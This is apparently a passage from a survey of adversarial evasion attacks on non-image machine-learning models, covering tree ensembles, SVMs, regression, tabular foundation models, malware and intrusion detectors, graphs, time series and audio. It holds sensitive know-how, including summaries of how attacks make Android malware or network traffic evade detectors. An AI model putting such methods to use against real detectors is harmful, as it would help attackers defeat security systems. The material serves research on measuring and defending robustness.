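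*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) found that 9 of the 57 features in an ordinary random forest for detecting spam appeared in at least 80% of the trees, which gives a spammer obvious targets. Its method spreads the trees over more features and uses a random subset of trees for each prediction. The paper measures robustness by the cost of the features an attacker must modify, and this measure cannot be converted into an average accuracy over L-infinity budgets or a minimum distance. Strong attacks and several defences already exist for tree ensembles. The main gap is comparable measurements, which exact methods could supply for models small enough to solve.

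### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

A linear support vector machine computes a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the nearest adversarial example has a simple formula. Under the L2 norm, the distance to that example is the absolute value of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weight vector. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 10, the weight vector has norm 5 and the distance is 10 / 5 = 2.

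Curved boundaries are harder to handle. They are usually produced with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares the input x with stored training examples xᵢ by computing exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). The larger γ is, the faster this value falls to zero with distance, leaving wide areas where the score is almost flat.

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) measured how γ affects gradient-descent attacks on a model that classifies handwritten digits. With γ = 0.01, the attack made the model misclassify every 3 as a 4 within 30 steps. With γ = 0.5, it succeeded for only 5.3% of the images. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was no worse at the larger value, so increasing γ looks like a defence with no drawback.

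Han and Rubinstein's second attack casts doubt on this. It lowers the ratio between the current class's score and the runner-up's, rather than only the current class's score. Against models of all ten digits with γ = 0.5, success rose from about 24% to 100%, with about the same total change to the image. On a second set of digits, it rose from 38.2% to 71.2%. This attack can't be used to check the results for 3s and 4s, because with only two classes the two scores are opposites and their ratio is always −1. The low success rates there may be another case of the flat gradients that misled Biggio and colleagues at first. Research on support vector machines with RBF kernels most needs an attack strong enough that its failure is evidence of robustness, because without one it is hard to tell which defences work.

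The output of a nearest-neighbour classifier stays constant until an input's most similar training examples change, so it has no useful gradient either. With a single neighbour, though, the nearest adversarial example can still be found exactly. Take one training example b from another class. The altered input x′ must be at least as close to b as to every example a of the original class:

‖x′ − b‖² ≤ ‖x′ − a‖².

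Expanding both sides gives a ‖x′‖² term on each, and these cancel to leave a linear condition on x′. Minimising the L2 change under such conditions is a standard problem, which the evaluator solves once for each possible b, keeping the smallest answer. For example, suppose the data lie on a line, with the input at 2, an example of its own class at 0 and an example of the other class at 10. The boundary is at 5, so the distance is 3. If the classifier uses more neighbours, the evaluator has to consider combinations of examples, and the number of problems grows quickly.

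Han and Rubinstein cite earlier work in which adversarial examples fooled nearest-neighbour classifiers, including examples made on other models. But neither their own experiments nor the comparisons by Kantchelian and colleagues and by Rajhans and Khawarev include a nearest-neighbour classifier. Since attacks are available, the more obvious gap is again the lack of measurements for comparing these classifiers with other families.

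### Regression

When a model predicts a quantity, almost any change to the input moves the prediction a little, so an evaluator has to decide how much movement counts as a successful attack. The evaluator can set a tolerance, such as 100 euros, and count any larger error as a success. An attack can also count as successful if it moves the prediction across a limit that matters in the application, such as the boundary between two price bands. Alternatively, the evaluator can avoid the decision by reporting the average error after the attack.

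The usual error measures can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose a model quotes the correct insurance premium to each of ten customers. Attack A lowers every quote by 50 euros. Attack B lowers one quote by 400 euros and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 50 | 40 |
| Root mean squared error | 50 | 126 |
| Share of errors above 100 euros | 0% | 10% |

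Attack A is stronger by the first measure, and attack B is stronger by the other two. None of the three measures reflects the direction of the error, though a customer gains only from a lower quote. An attack can even make the model more accurate. If the correct premium is 1,000 euros and the model quotes 1,100, a customer who gets the quote down to 1,000 saves 100 euros and eliminates the error.

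The choice of loss also affects the search. PGD often works on a neural network for regression if the attacker maximises the squared error. But if the initial prediction is exactly right, the gradient of the squared error is zero and the search cannot start. The attacker can avoid this by starting from a random nearby point, or by maximising or minimising the prediction instead of the error.

For tree ensembles, exact methods extend easily to regression because they already work with a sum of numbers. If the three-tree model above predicted a quantity, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 could lower its output from +2 to −1 but no further. An evaluator could report this range for every input without choosing a tolerance. But Chen and colleagues tested their verifier only on classifiers.

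Research on regression is short of both attacks and comparable measurements. Very few of the attacks on tabular data counted earlier can target regression models. New attacks, like defences, would be hard to compare until researchers agree on what counts as success.

### Anomaly detection and clustering

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like, scores each new input by how unusual it is, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The attacker usually wants a harmful input to score low. An attack's success depends on the threshold as well as the model. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6 is enough if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison of two detectors needs the same false alarm rate for both. Clean accuracy is not very useful here because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate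 if only one input in a thousand is harmful.

Attacks on anomaly detectors are not new. In mimicry attacks, an intruder disguises malicious network packets as normal traffic. Biggio and colleagues named the extra term in their attack after mimicry attacks. The term relies on an estimate of how common an input is among legitimate examples. This estimate is itself a simple anomaly detector, so their method is close to an attack on one.

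Exact attacks should also be possible for some detectors. An isolation forest, for example, uses random trees and treats an input as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest of the data. The score depends on the average depth of the leaves the input reaches, and each leaf's depth is fixed, so a program like the one for tree ensembles could search for the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold.

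Clustering sorts unlabelled data into groups, so there are no correct labels for counting errors. An attacker may want to move an input into another group, for instance to get the offers a shop makes to a different type of customer. If the groups are fixed and each input joins the group with the nearest centre, the geometry is the same as for nearest neighbours. With centres at 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5, so a customer at 3 has to move by 2 to reach it.

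In many applications, however, the software recalculates the clusters when new data arrive. An altered input then also moves the cluster centres, so the attack is partly poisoning. The evaluator also has to compare two groupings whose numbering is arbitrary, for example by counting how many pairs of inputs stay together. Clustering needs an agreed definition of evasion before attacks or defences can be compared. Anomaly detection already has a clear enough definition and mainly needs results at matched false alarm rates.

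### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. TabPFN and TabICL, two of the best known, learn in advance from many synthetic tables. To make a prediction, the model reads labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify. Altering only the row to classify is evasion, while altering the context is poisoning. These models have gradients, so PGD applies, but a white-box attacker needs the context as well as the parameters.

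TabPFN performs well on poor data. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that it still performed well when the researchers added irrelevant features and wrong labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares it with XGBoost on 49 datasets, on clean data and under eight kinds of disturbance. TabPFN had the higher average in all nine conditions, although in one the difference was within the margin of error. Most of these disturbances do not involve searching for the worst change to a particular row, so they give little indication of how well TabPFN would withstand evasion attacks.

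Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran such a search on TabPFNv2, TabICL and seven other models. They used data on loans, phishing websites and intensive-care patients, and required altered rows to obey each dataset's rules. Their strongest attack, CAA, uses gradients first and then an evolutionary search, which also works on tree-based models. The table shows selected scores before and after CAA.

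| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |

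The foundation models are far less robust than STG, the most robust of the other models, but about as robust as XGBoost and more robust than TabNet. The evolutionary search made the attack much stronger. On the phishing data, TabICL still scored 82.9% when the attack used only its gradient part.

Djilani and colleagues call their score robust accuracy, but they compute it only on rows whose true class is positive. Most researchers call this recall. A model that labelled every row positive would score 100%, so these numbers should not be compared with robust accuracy from other papers.

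These scores are also upper bounds, and probably loose ones. On the phishing data, both foundation models' scores more than halved when the evolutionary search ran for 200 steps instead of 50, and the table uses 100. On the loan data, adversarial examples made against another neural network, VIME, reduced TabICL's score to 8.8%, slightly lower than the direct attack did.

Keeping the context secret helps more on some datasets than on others. On the loan data, an attacker who had TabPFNv2 but only a tenth of the target's context lowered the score to 46.0%, while an attacker with the full context lowered it to 9.2%. The difference was much smaller on the intensive-care data, where the scores were 36.9% with a tenth of the context and 30.8% with all of it.

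The same team proposed a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and replaces rows in the context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. It raised TabPFNv2's score against CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on the loans data and from 25.2% to 69.4% on the phishing data, while ordinary adversarial training of the parameters reached only 12.0% and 31.2%. But the gain depended on the attack used to build the new context. When the team used only the gradient part of CAA, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% against that part on the phishing data but 25.9% against the full attack, hardly better than with no defence. An attack designed specifically against the altered context might lower the other scores too.

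Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network intrusion datasets. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model, ran a version of PGD on the imitation and transferred the altered rows to the original. As a control, they added random noise with the same budget. On one dataset, with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations, the share of rows on which TabICL's answer changed was 35.1 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise. With a budget of 0.5, the difference was only 0.6 points, because noise alone was almost as effective. On the other dataset, the difference instead grew with the budget, from 0.1 points to 51.4. Without the control, readers could mistake a high success rate at a large budget for evidence of a strong attack.

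The results of the two evasion studies cannot be combined into a ranking. Djilani and colleagues used a white-box attack that obeyed each dataset's rules and scored the models by recall. Nassiri and colleagues used a weaker transfer attack but let it change every feature freely, even if no real network traffic could produce the result. They counted only rows that the model had classified correctly. Attacks on tabular foundation models are available, but comparable measurements and independently tested defences are scarce. The models are also changing quickly. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists three newer ones that neither evasion study tested: TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM.

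## Data types other than images

The transfer attack that Nassiri and colleagues ran on network records could change every feature freely, just as an attack on an image may change every pixel. This works for images because all pixels share one scale. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an attacker can give any pixel any value on that scale and still have a valid picture. If the changes are small, the picture also looks the same to a person, so its true class stays the same. A small norm budget therefore keeps an image valid and preserves its meaning, but it guarantees neither on most other data.

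Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that reads the sequence of calls a program makes to the operating system. An attacker could replace WriteFile with ReadFile, a different operation on the same medium, or with RegSetValueEx, a similar operation on a different medium, the Windows registry. There is no sensible way to say which replacement is smaller, and either one might stop the program from working.

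Imperceptibility is also hard to define for tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) describe a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They ask whether changing the amount from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is.

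Encoding the categories as numbers doesn't help much. Software often represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so switching from Android to iPhone changes two entries by 1 each, which gives an L2 length of √2, about 1.41. If the numerical features run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 rules out every change of category but allows an income to move from the lowest value in the data to the highest.

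Small changes can also produce odd records. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that census records altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) visibly depart from the distribution of the originals. A simple check for unusual records might catch them.

### Feasibility constraints on tables

A feasibility constraint is a rule that an altered record must obey to be possible in the application. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds in their review of tabular attacks. Mutability constraints specify which features an attacker cannot change, structural constraints set valid types and ranges (a category must come from a fixed list, for example), and inter-feature dependencies are relations between features that must hold. Researchers usually require an altered record to satisfy these constraints as well as the norm budget.

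Suppose a loan applicant has 20,000 euros of mortgage debt and 5,000 of card debt, for a total of 25,000. A gradient attack lowers only the total, to 24,000, which makes the record invalid because the two debts still add up to 25,000. If the mortgage cannot change, the usual ways of enforcing the rules affect this record as follows.

| Method | What it does | Mortgage, card debt, total |
|---|---|---|
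| Masking | Blocks changes to fixed features | 20,000, 5,000, 24,000 (still invalid) |
| Penalty term | Lowers the attack's objective by the size of the violation, here 1,000 | 20,000, 5,000, 24,000 (still invalid, but later steps tend to correct it) |
| Projection | Moves to the nearest valid record, here under the L2 norm | 20,000, 4,500, 24,500 |
| Solver | Searches for values that satisfy all the rules, here keeping the new total | 20,000, 4,000, 24,000 |
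| Repair | Recalculates the total from its parts | 20,000, 5,000, 25,000 |

Repair restores the original record because the attack changed only the total. An attack that uses repair has to change the parts instead. If it lowers the card debt to 4,000, the repair step sets the total to 24,000 and the record is valid.

Masking cannot enforce relations between features, and a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. Repair needs a formula that computes one feature from others. Solvers can handle more complicated logic, but they need a list of rules. CaFA, an attack that runs projected gradient descent (PGD) and then a solver, extracts its rules from the data automatically. Djilani and colleagues considered CaFA for their tests of tabular foundation models but found that it could not handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

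Most researchers who enforce relations explicitly write the rules by hand. Others train a generative model on real records and hope its output respects the same relations, but often it does not. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can break the rules.

Errors in the rules also distort the robustness score. A missing rule lets the attack use impossible records, which makes the model look weaker than it is. If a rule is too strict, the attack misses changes that a real attacker could make, and the model looks stronger than it is. Two evaluations of the same model with the same norm budget can therefore produce different scores only because one team wrote more rules.

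### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The strongest attack Djilani and colleagues used was the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built it by combining a fast gradient search called CAPGD with a slower genetic search called MOEVA.

1. CAPGD starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. At each step, it changes the record in the direction that most increases the model's loss minus the penalties for broken rules. It also carries over part of the previous step's movement, and it projects the result back into the norm budget.
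3. It repairs the record by recalculating every feature that a rule defines in terms of others.
4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress has stalled, for example if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
5. If CAPGD finds no valid adversarial example, MOEVA takes over. It keeps a population of altered records, varies them over many generations and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

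Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five types of neural network and four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only records of the class that matters most in each application, such as phishing addresses or traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). If an attack produced an invalid record, they counted the model as correct. The table gives some of the robust accuracies, in percent. CPGD is an older gradient attack that uses penalties but shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule.

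| Data | Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
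| Botnet | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CPGD, the older gradient attack, found valid adversarial examples for only 132 records across all the datasets. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 records where every other gradient attack in the comparison failed. An earlier version of the method, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), still ran CPGD as a first stage.

On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD failed completely. An evaluator who used only gradients would have reported a robust accuracy of 96.1% for TabNet, even though the genetic search could fool it on every record. CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was STG on the loan data, where another search method lowered it to 53.0%.

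CAA runs the faster gradient stage before MOEVA, which saves time when the gradient stage succeeds. For one network on the loan data, CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, the gradient stage found nothing, so CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA.

Even MOEVA's standard 100 rounds of genetic search were too few to give final figures. After 100 rounds, a network called RLN scored 94.0% on the botnet data and VIME scored 40.8%. With 200 rounds, both fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds both fell to zero. Raising the perturbation budget made little difference. STG and TabTransformer held up even after 1,000 rounds, so they may be robust on this data or may need a different attack.

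### Problem space and feature space

Rules on features are enough only if every record that obeys them could come from a real object. For software, that is often untrue.

DREBIN, a well-known detector of malicious Android apps, represents each app as a long list of ones and zeros that record whether it contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. The list is a point in feature space, while the app belongs to the problem space. An attack such as PGD can find a list that DREBIN would classify as benign, but there is usually no procedure for turning a list back into an app, and some lists match no possible app. This is hardly a problem with images, because an attacker can set the pixels directly.

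Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, ask researchers to specify four things about an attack on real objects:

- the transformations available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it
- the semantics that must stay the same, for example that the malware still does its damage
- plausibility, meaning that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it
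- the preprocessing that the attack must survive, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, still uses these criteria. They are harder to check than a norm. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run both on a set of tests and compare the results. Experts may need to inspect the altered objects to judge whether they are plausible. Preprocessing can also undo an attack that seems successful in feature space. For example, if an attacker adds permissions that an app never uses, a simple check can find and remove them.

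Changing one feature of a real object often has side effects on other features. Suppose a detector flags any app with a score above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.8. The attacker adds a component common in harmless apps, which by itself would lower the score by 2, to −0.2. But the component's code also needs a permission that raises the score by 0.5, so the finished app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and for software they are generally infeasible to calculate in advance.

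Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack in the problem space, where the attacker changes real objects such as files, can exist only if one exists in feature space, provided that the rules on features reflect what is possible for real objects. A defender who proves that no permitted change to the features fools the model has therefore ruled out attacks using real files too. However, a successful attack in feature space may pose no threat, because it may not be possible with a real file.

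Their own attack produces working Android apps. It takes pieces of code from harmless apps, along with everything each piece needs to run, and inserts them into malware. It only adds code, so that the malicious part keeps working. In tests on a collection of 170,000 apps, with full knowledge of the detector, it evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Producing each modified app took a few minutes on average.

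#### Budgets for software

Some evaluations of malware detectors limit the number of features an attacker can change instead of using a norm. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with one track for attacks on DREBIN's features and another for attacks on real apps. In the feature track, detectors first had to flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. The organisers then measured how much malware each detector still caught when an attacker could change 25, 50 or 100 of up to 1,461,078 features. The track for real apps allowed at most 100 changed features.

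Entries within each track are therefore comparable, but the cap of 100 feature changes is a convention. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a cap matters less for attacks on real objects. A malware author has little reason to stop at 100 changes if a bigger change still works and looks normal.

Attackers can easily alter almost any feature that a malware detector collects without running the file, for example by adding useless sections or calls. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes a monotonic detector, whose suspicion score never falls when a feature's value rises. If the attacker's changes can only raise feature values, they cannot turn a detected file into an undetected one. The paper also proves that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably chosen features. However, a monotonic detector cannot count signs of harmlessness in a file's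 favour, which probably reduces its accuracy somewhat.

#### Network traffic

In *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification*, McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022) note that a suitable firewall rejects malformed packets. Altered traffic therefore has to follow the network's protocols and still carry out the attack.

*SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, illustrates this with Slowloris, which overwhelms a web server by keeping many connections open. In the example, the attacker sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that has been silent for 30 seconds. Suppose a detector accepts the following three altered versions of the attack as harmless traffic.

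| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Largest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | 2 seconds | The attack works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | 2 seconds | The server closes the connection, so the traffic is harmless |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | 6 seconds | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

The versions with gaps of 22–28 and 18–32 seconds are the same distance from the original under every norm, since both change each value by 2, but only one is a working attack. A rule that the shortest gap cannot exceed the longest would exclude the impossible version but not the harmless one. An evaluator has to know the server's timeout to exclude the harmless version.

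### Whether training on unrealistic attacks helps

Realistic attacks are slow to generate. AIMED repeatedly modifies a Windows malware file and runs it in an isolated environment to see whether it still works, which takes about 45 seconds per example. PGD on the file's features takes about 0.002 seconds. Defenders would save time if training on the faster examples also protected models against the slower, realistic ones.

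Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether hardening models with unrealistic attacks protects them against realistic ones, using text, botnet traffic and malware. For text, the unrealistic attack replaced single characters ("pKorly executed comedy"), while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms ("faintly executed comedy"). For botnet traffic, they used PGD as the unrealistic attack and FENCE, which keeps related features consistent, as the realistic one. For malware, they used PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic attack on features, as the unrealistic attacks and AIMED as the realistic one. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, in percent.

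| Data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.25 | 76.83 (PGD), 75.75 (MoEvA2) | 95.24 |

Training on the unrealistic examples partly protected the text models and had almost no effect on the malware models. It completely protected the botnet traffic models, even though every PGD example broke the rules of the data. On malware, MoEvA2 did no better than PGD although all of its examples obeyed the known rules on features, so obeying those rules did not make the examples useful for training.

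Quadrupling the number of unrealistic training examples brought no further benefit for text or malware. The 2022 team concluded that if unrealistic examples do not help on a small scale, a larger computing budget will not help either.

They explain the differences by comparing how the attacks move an input. A cosine similarity of 1 means two attacks push in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE had average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, and both put most of their change into the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. On malware, the similarity between the unrealistic attacks and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved files much further than PGD did. On text, the directions were also similar (0.89 and 0.92 on two datasets), but the synonym attack produced a much wider spread of examples.

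This explanation is plausible, but three applications are too few to establish it. Each application also used a different type of model and a different training procedure. For malware, the unrealistic examples were also much closer to the originals, so it is hard to tell which property made them useless for training.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that adapt as malware changes over time, and concluded that adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware. Adversarial training on the original data was essential against PGD. Against MalGuise, which modifies the program file itself, it helped only marginally and severely reduced detection of unaltered malware.

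On tabular data, the results of adversarial training depend on the model. Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary PGD examples and then attacked them with CAA. On the loan data, RLN's robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 63.0%, while VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. TabNet's accuracy on the class under attack fell to 0.0% even on unaltered records. Defenders cannot assume that low-compute training will work and have to test the result with a realistic attack.

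### Graphs, time series and audio

#### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes, such as bank accounts, joined by edges, such as payments. An attacker can add or remove edges, change a node's features or create new nodes. The usual measure of an attack's size is the number of edges it changes, but the same number can be a much larger change for one node than for another.

Results for attacks that add edges to a graph would be easier to interpret if the attacker's budget were reported relative to the number of existing edges. Suppose a model scores an account by averaging its neighbours' suspicion scores and flags it if the average is 0.5 or more. An account with 4 neighbours that average 0.8 can evade the model by adding 3 edges to accounts with a score of zero, which lowers its average to 3.2 / 7, or about 0.46. An account with 40 such neighbours needs 25 new edges, so a budget of 5 edges is more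 than enough for the first account but far too small for the second.

It also matters whether an attacker can make a given change to the graph in practice. A fraudster can send payments from their own accounts but cannot easily delete a payment between strangers. In a graph of which functions in a program call each other, adding an edge requires adding a working call to the code.

Evaluators also have to state whether the attacker changes the graph before or after training. Some graph models learn from the same graph that contains the nodes they will classify. Changing this graph before training is a poisoning attack, so its success rate should not be compared with that of an evasion attack.

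#### Time series

Norms measure changes to a time series without accounting for the order of the readings, so a trivial change can have a large norm. If a sensor reports 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and the attacker delays the peak by one reading, the series becomes 0, 0, 0, 10, 0. The L-infinity norm of this change is 10, the full height of the peak, although an operator might not notice the delay. A small change to every reading might have a much lower norm and still stand out as unnatural jitter.

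*Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks on systems that combine computers with physical equipment. In one example, an attacker alters sensor readings from a tank of sulphuric acid so that a model fails to detect a coming overflow. The false level must stay below the maximum the sensor can report and agree with related readings. If 5 litres a minute flow in and 3 flow out, the volume must rise by 2 litres a minute, so an attacker who reports a constant volume must also falsify one of the flow readings.

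Some attacks account for dependencies between readings. ConAML, described in Dyrmishi and colleagues' tabular review, uses gradients to change the independent readings and then adjusts the dependent ones to match. Wang and colleagues' survey gives little evidence about the worst case because it excludes white-box attacks, which they consider less realistic in these systems.

#### Audio

Digital audio is a list of sound-pressure values, often 16,000 or more per second. An attacker adds a quiet sound so that a system transcribes the wrong words or recognises the wrong speaker. Audio is closer to images than to software in that the attacker can usually turn the altered values back into a real recording.

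Whether an added sound counts as small depends on the rest of the recording. If the speech peaks at 10,000 on the recording's scale and the added sound peaks at 100, the added sound is 20 × log₁₀(100 / 10,000) = −40 decibels relative to the speech. In a quiet passage that peaks at 200, the same sound is only 6 decibels below the speech and much easier to hear. An L-infinity budget sets the same limit for both passages, so a budget relative to the surrounding sound would be closer to what a listener notices.

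Pierazzi and colleagues list noise filters among the preprocessing steps that an attack on audio may have to survive. If the attacker plays the sound through a loudspeaker, the attack must also survive room echoes and microphone distortion. A success rate measured on files sent straight to the model is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work in a real room.

### Whether an attack must preserve the true class

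If an attack changes the true class along with the input, the model's new answer may be correct, in which case there is no error to count. Feasibility constraints do not prevent this, because a valid record can describe a different case, such as a loan applicant who has lost a job.

Kireev and colleagues, among others, object to requiring that a tabular attack preserve the true class. They call the requirement counterproductive because a feasible attack within the attacker's budget is a threat whether or not it preserves the class. They also object to requiring that the attack be imperceptible. A fraudster who raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 and still evades the detector has made an obvious change, which makes the attack more worrying.

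Some researchers propose measuring changes to an input by what they cost the attacker. The cost can be in dollars, can differ between raising and lowering a feature, and can add up over several changes. Early research on spam used a similar idea, but most researchers switched to norms once attention moved to images.

With only a cost limit, an evaluation can still count an attack that loses money as a success. Suppose a fraudster with a budget of $300 can evade a detector by switching phones for $250. The attack counts as a success even on a $200 transaction, where the fraudster would lose $50. On a $2,000 transaction, the same switch leaves a profit of $1,750. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and count an attack only if its utility reaches a chosen margin. In their experiments, defences that treated every record as equally important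 sometimes reduced robustness against attackers who valued some records more than others.

An attacker probably knows what each change costs, but a defender has to estimate it, which is difficult. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

The two positions are closer for malware than for loans. Malware that no longer does damage brings its author no gain, so a measure based on gain excludes it, just as a rule about preserving the class would. With loans, the correct decision depends on what the applicant did. In the earlier example, recorded card debt fell from 5,000 to 4,000 euros. If the applicant hid 1,000 euros of debt, the risk is unchanged and approving the loan is a mistake. If the applicant paid it off, the risk may be lower and the model may be right to approve the loan.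 The altered record is the same in both cases, and robust accuracy counts both approvals as errors if the original label was "reject".

Scoring an attack by the money the lender loses avoids this problem, because a justified approval does not count as a failure. Robust accuracy makes sense when the evaluator has good reason to believe the true class has not changed. A paper that reports it for tabular data should explain why the original labels still apply.

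Researchers also disagree about plausibility. Simonetto and colleagues consider it important where staff check suspicious cases by hand. Other researchers, cited in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review of tabular data, argue that people should judge the original object, such as a web page, because a large change in its features may be invisible on the page. Kireev and colleagues would subtract the expected loss from being discovered from the attacker's gain, which requires an estimate of how often inspectors would notice. Several teams have proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables, but Simonetto and colleagues found that none had tested its measure against human judgement or compared it with the others.

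## Attack strategies that evaluations leave out

Even when an evaluation allows the right changes to inputs, its result depends on how the attacker searches for them. The standard test, a white-box attack on a single model, omits attackers who work on a substitute model, can send only a few queries, use their knowledge of the field to alter inputs by hand, or attack another part of the system.

### Transfer from a substitute model

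In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) on it, and sends the resulting examples to the target. Models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so some of these examples fool the target too. Others fail because they exploit a quirk of the substitute. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and describe several ways to make examples less specific to one substitute, such as attacking several substitutes at once or randomly varying the image during the search.

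A transfer test measures how much protection a defender gains by keeping the parameters secret. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of examples fooling the substitute that also fool the target. If 800 of an attacker's 1,000 altered inputs fool the substitute and 200 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 25%, but the attack has succeeded on only 20% of the inputs.

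*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether black-box attacks still work on robustly trained models. The study ran 13 attacks on two versions of one network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Three of the newest attacks fooled the ordinary version on 81% to 90% of images, but no attack exceeded 17% against the version with adversarial training.

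They then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The table compares some of their success rates, in percent, with those of AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks. Swin-L's adversarial training was more elaborate than ResNet-50's.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Full access to the model | 43.84 | 25.98 |
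| Square Attack | Scores from queries | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip | Labels from queries | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| LGV | A substitute only | 2.92 | 1.03 |

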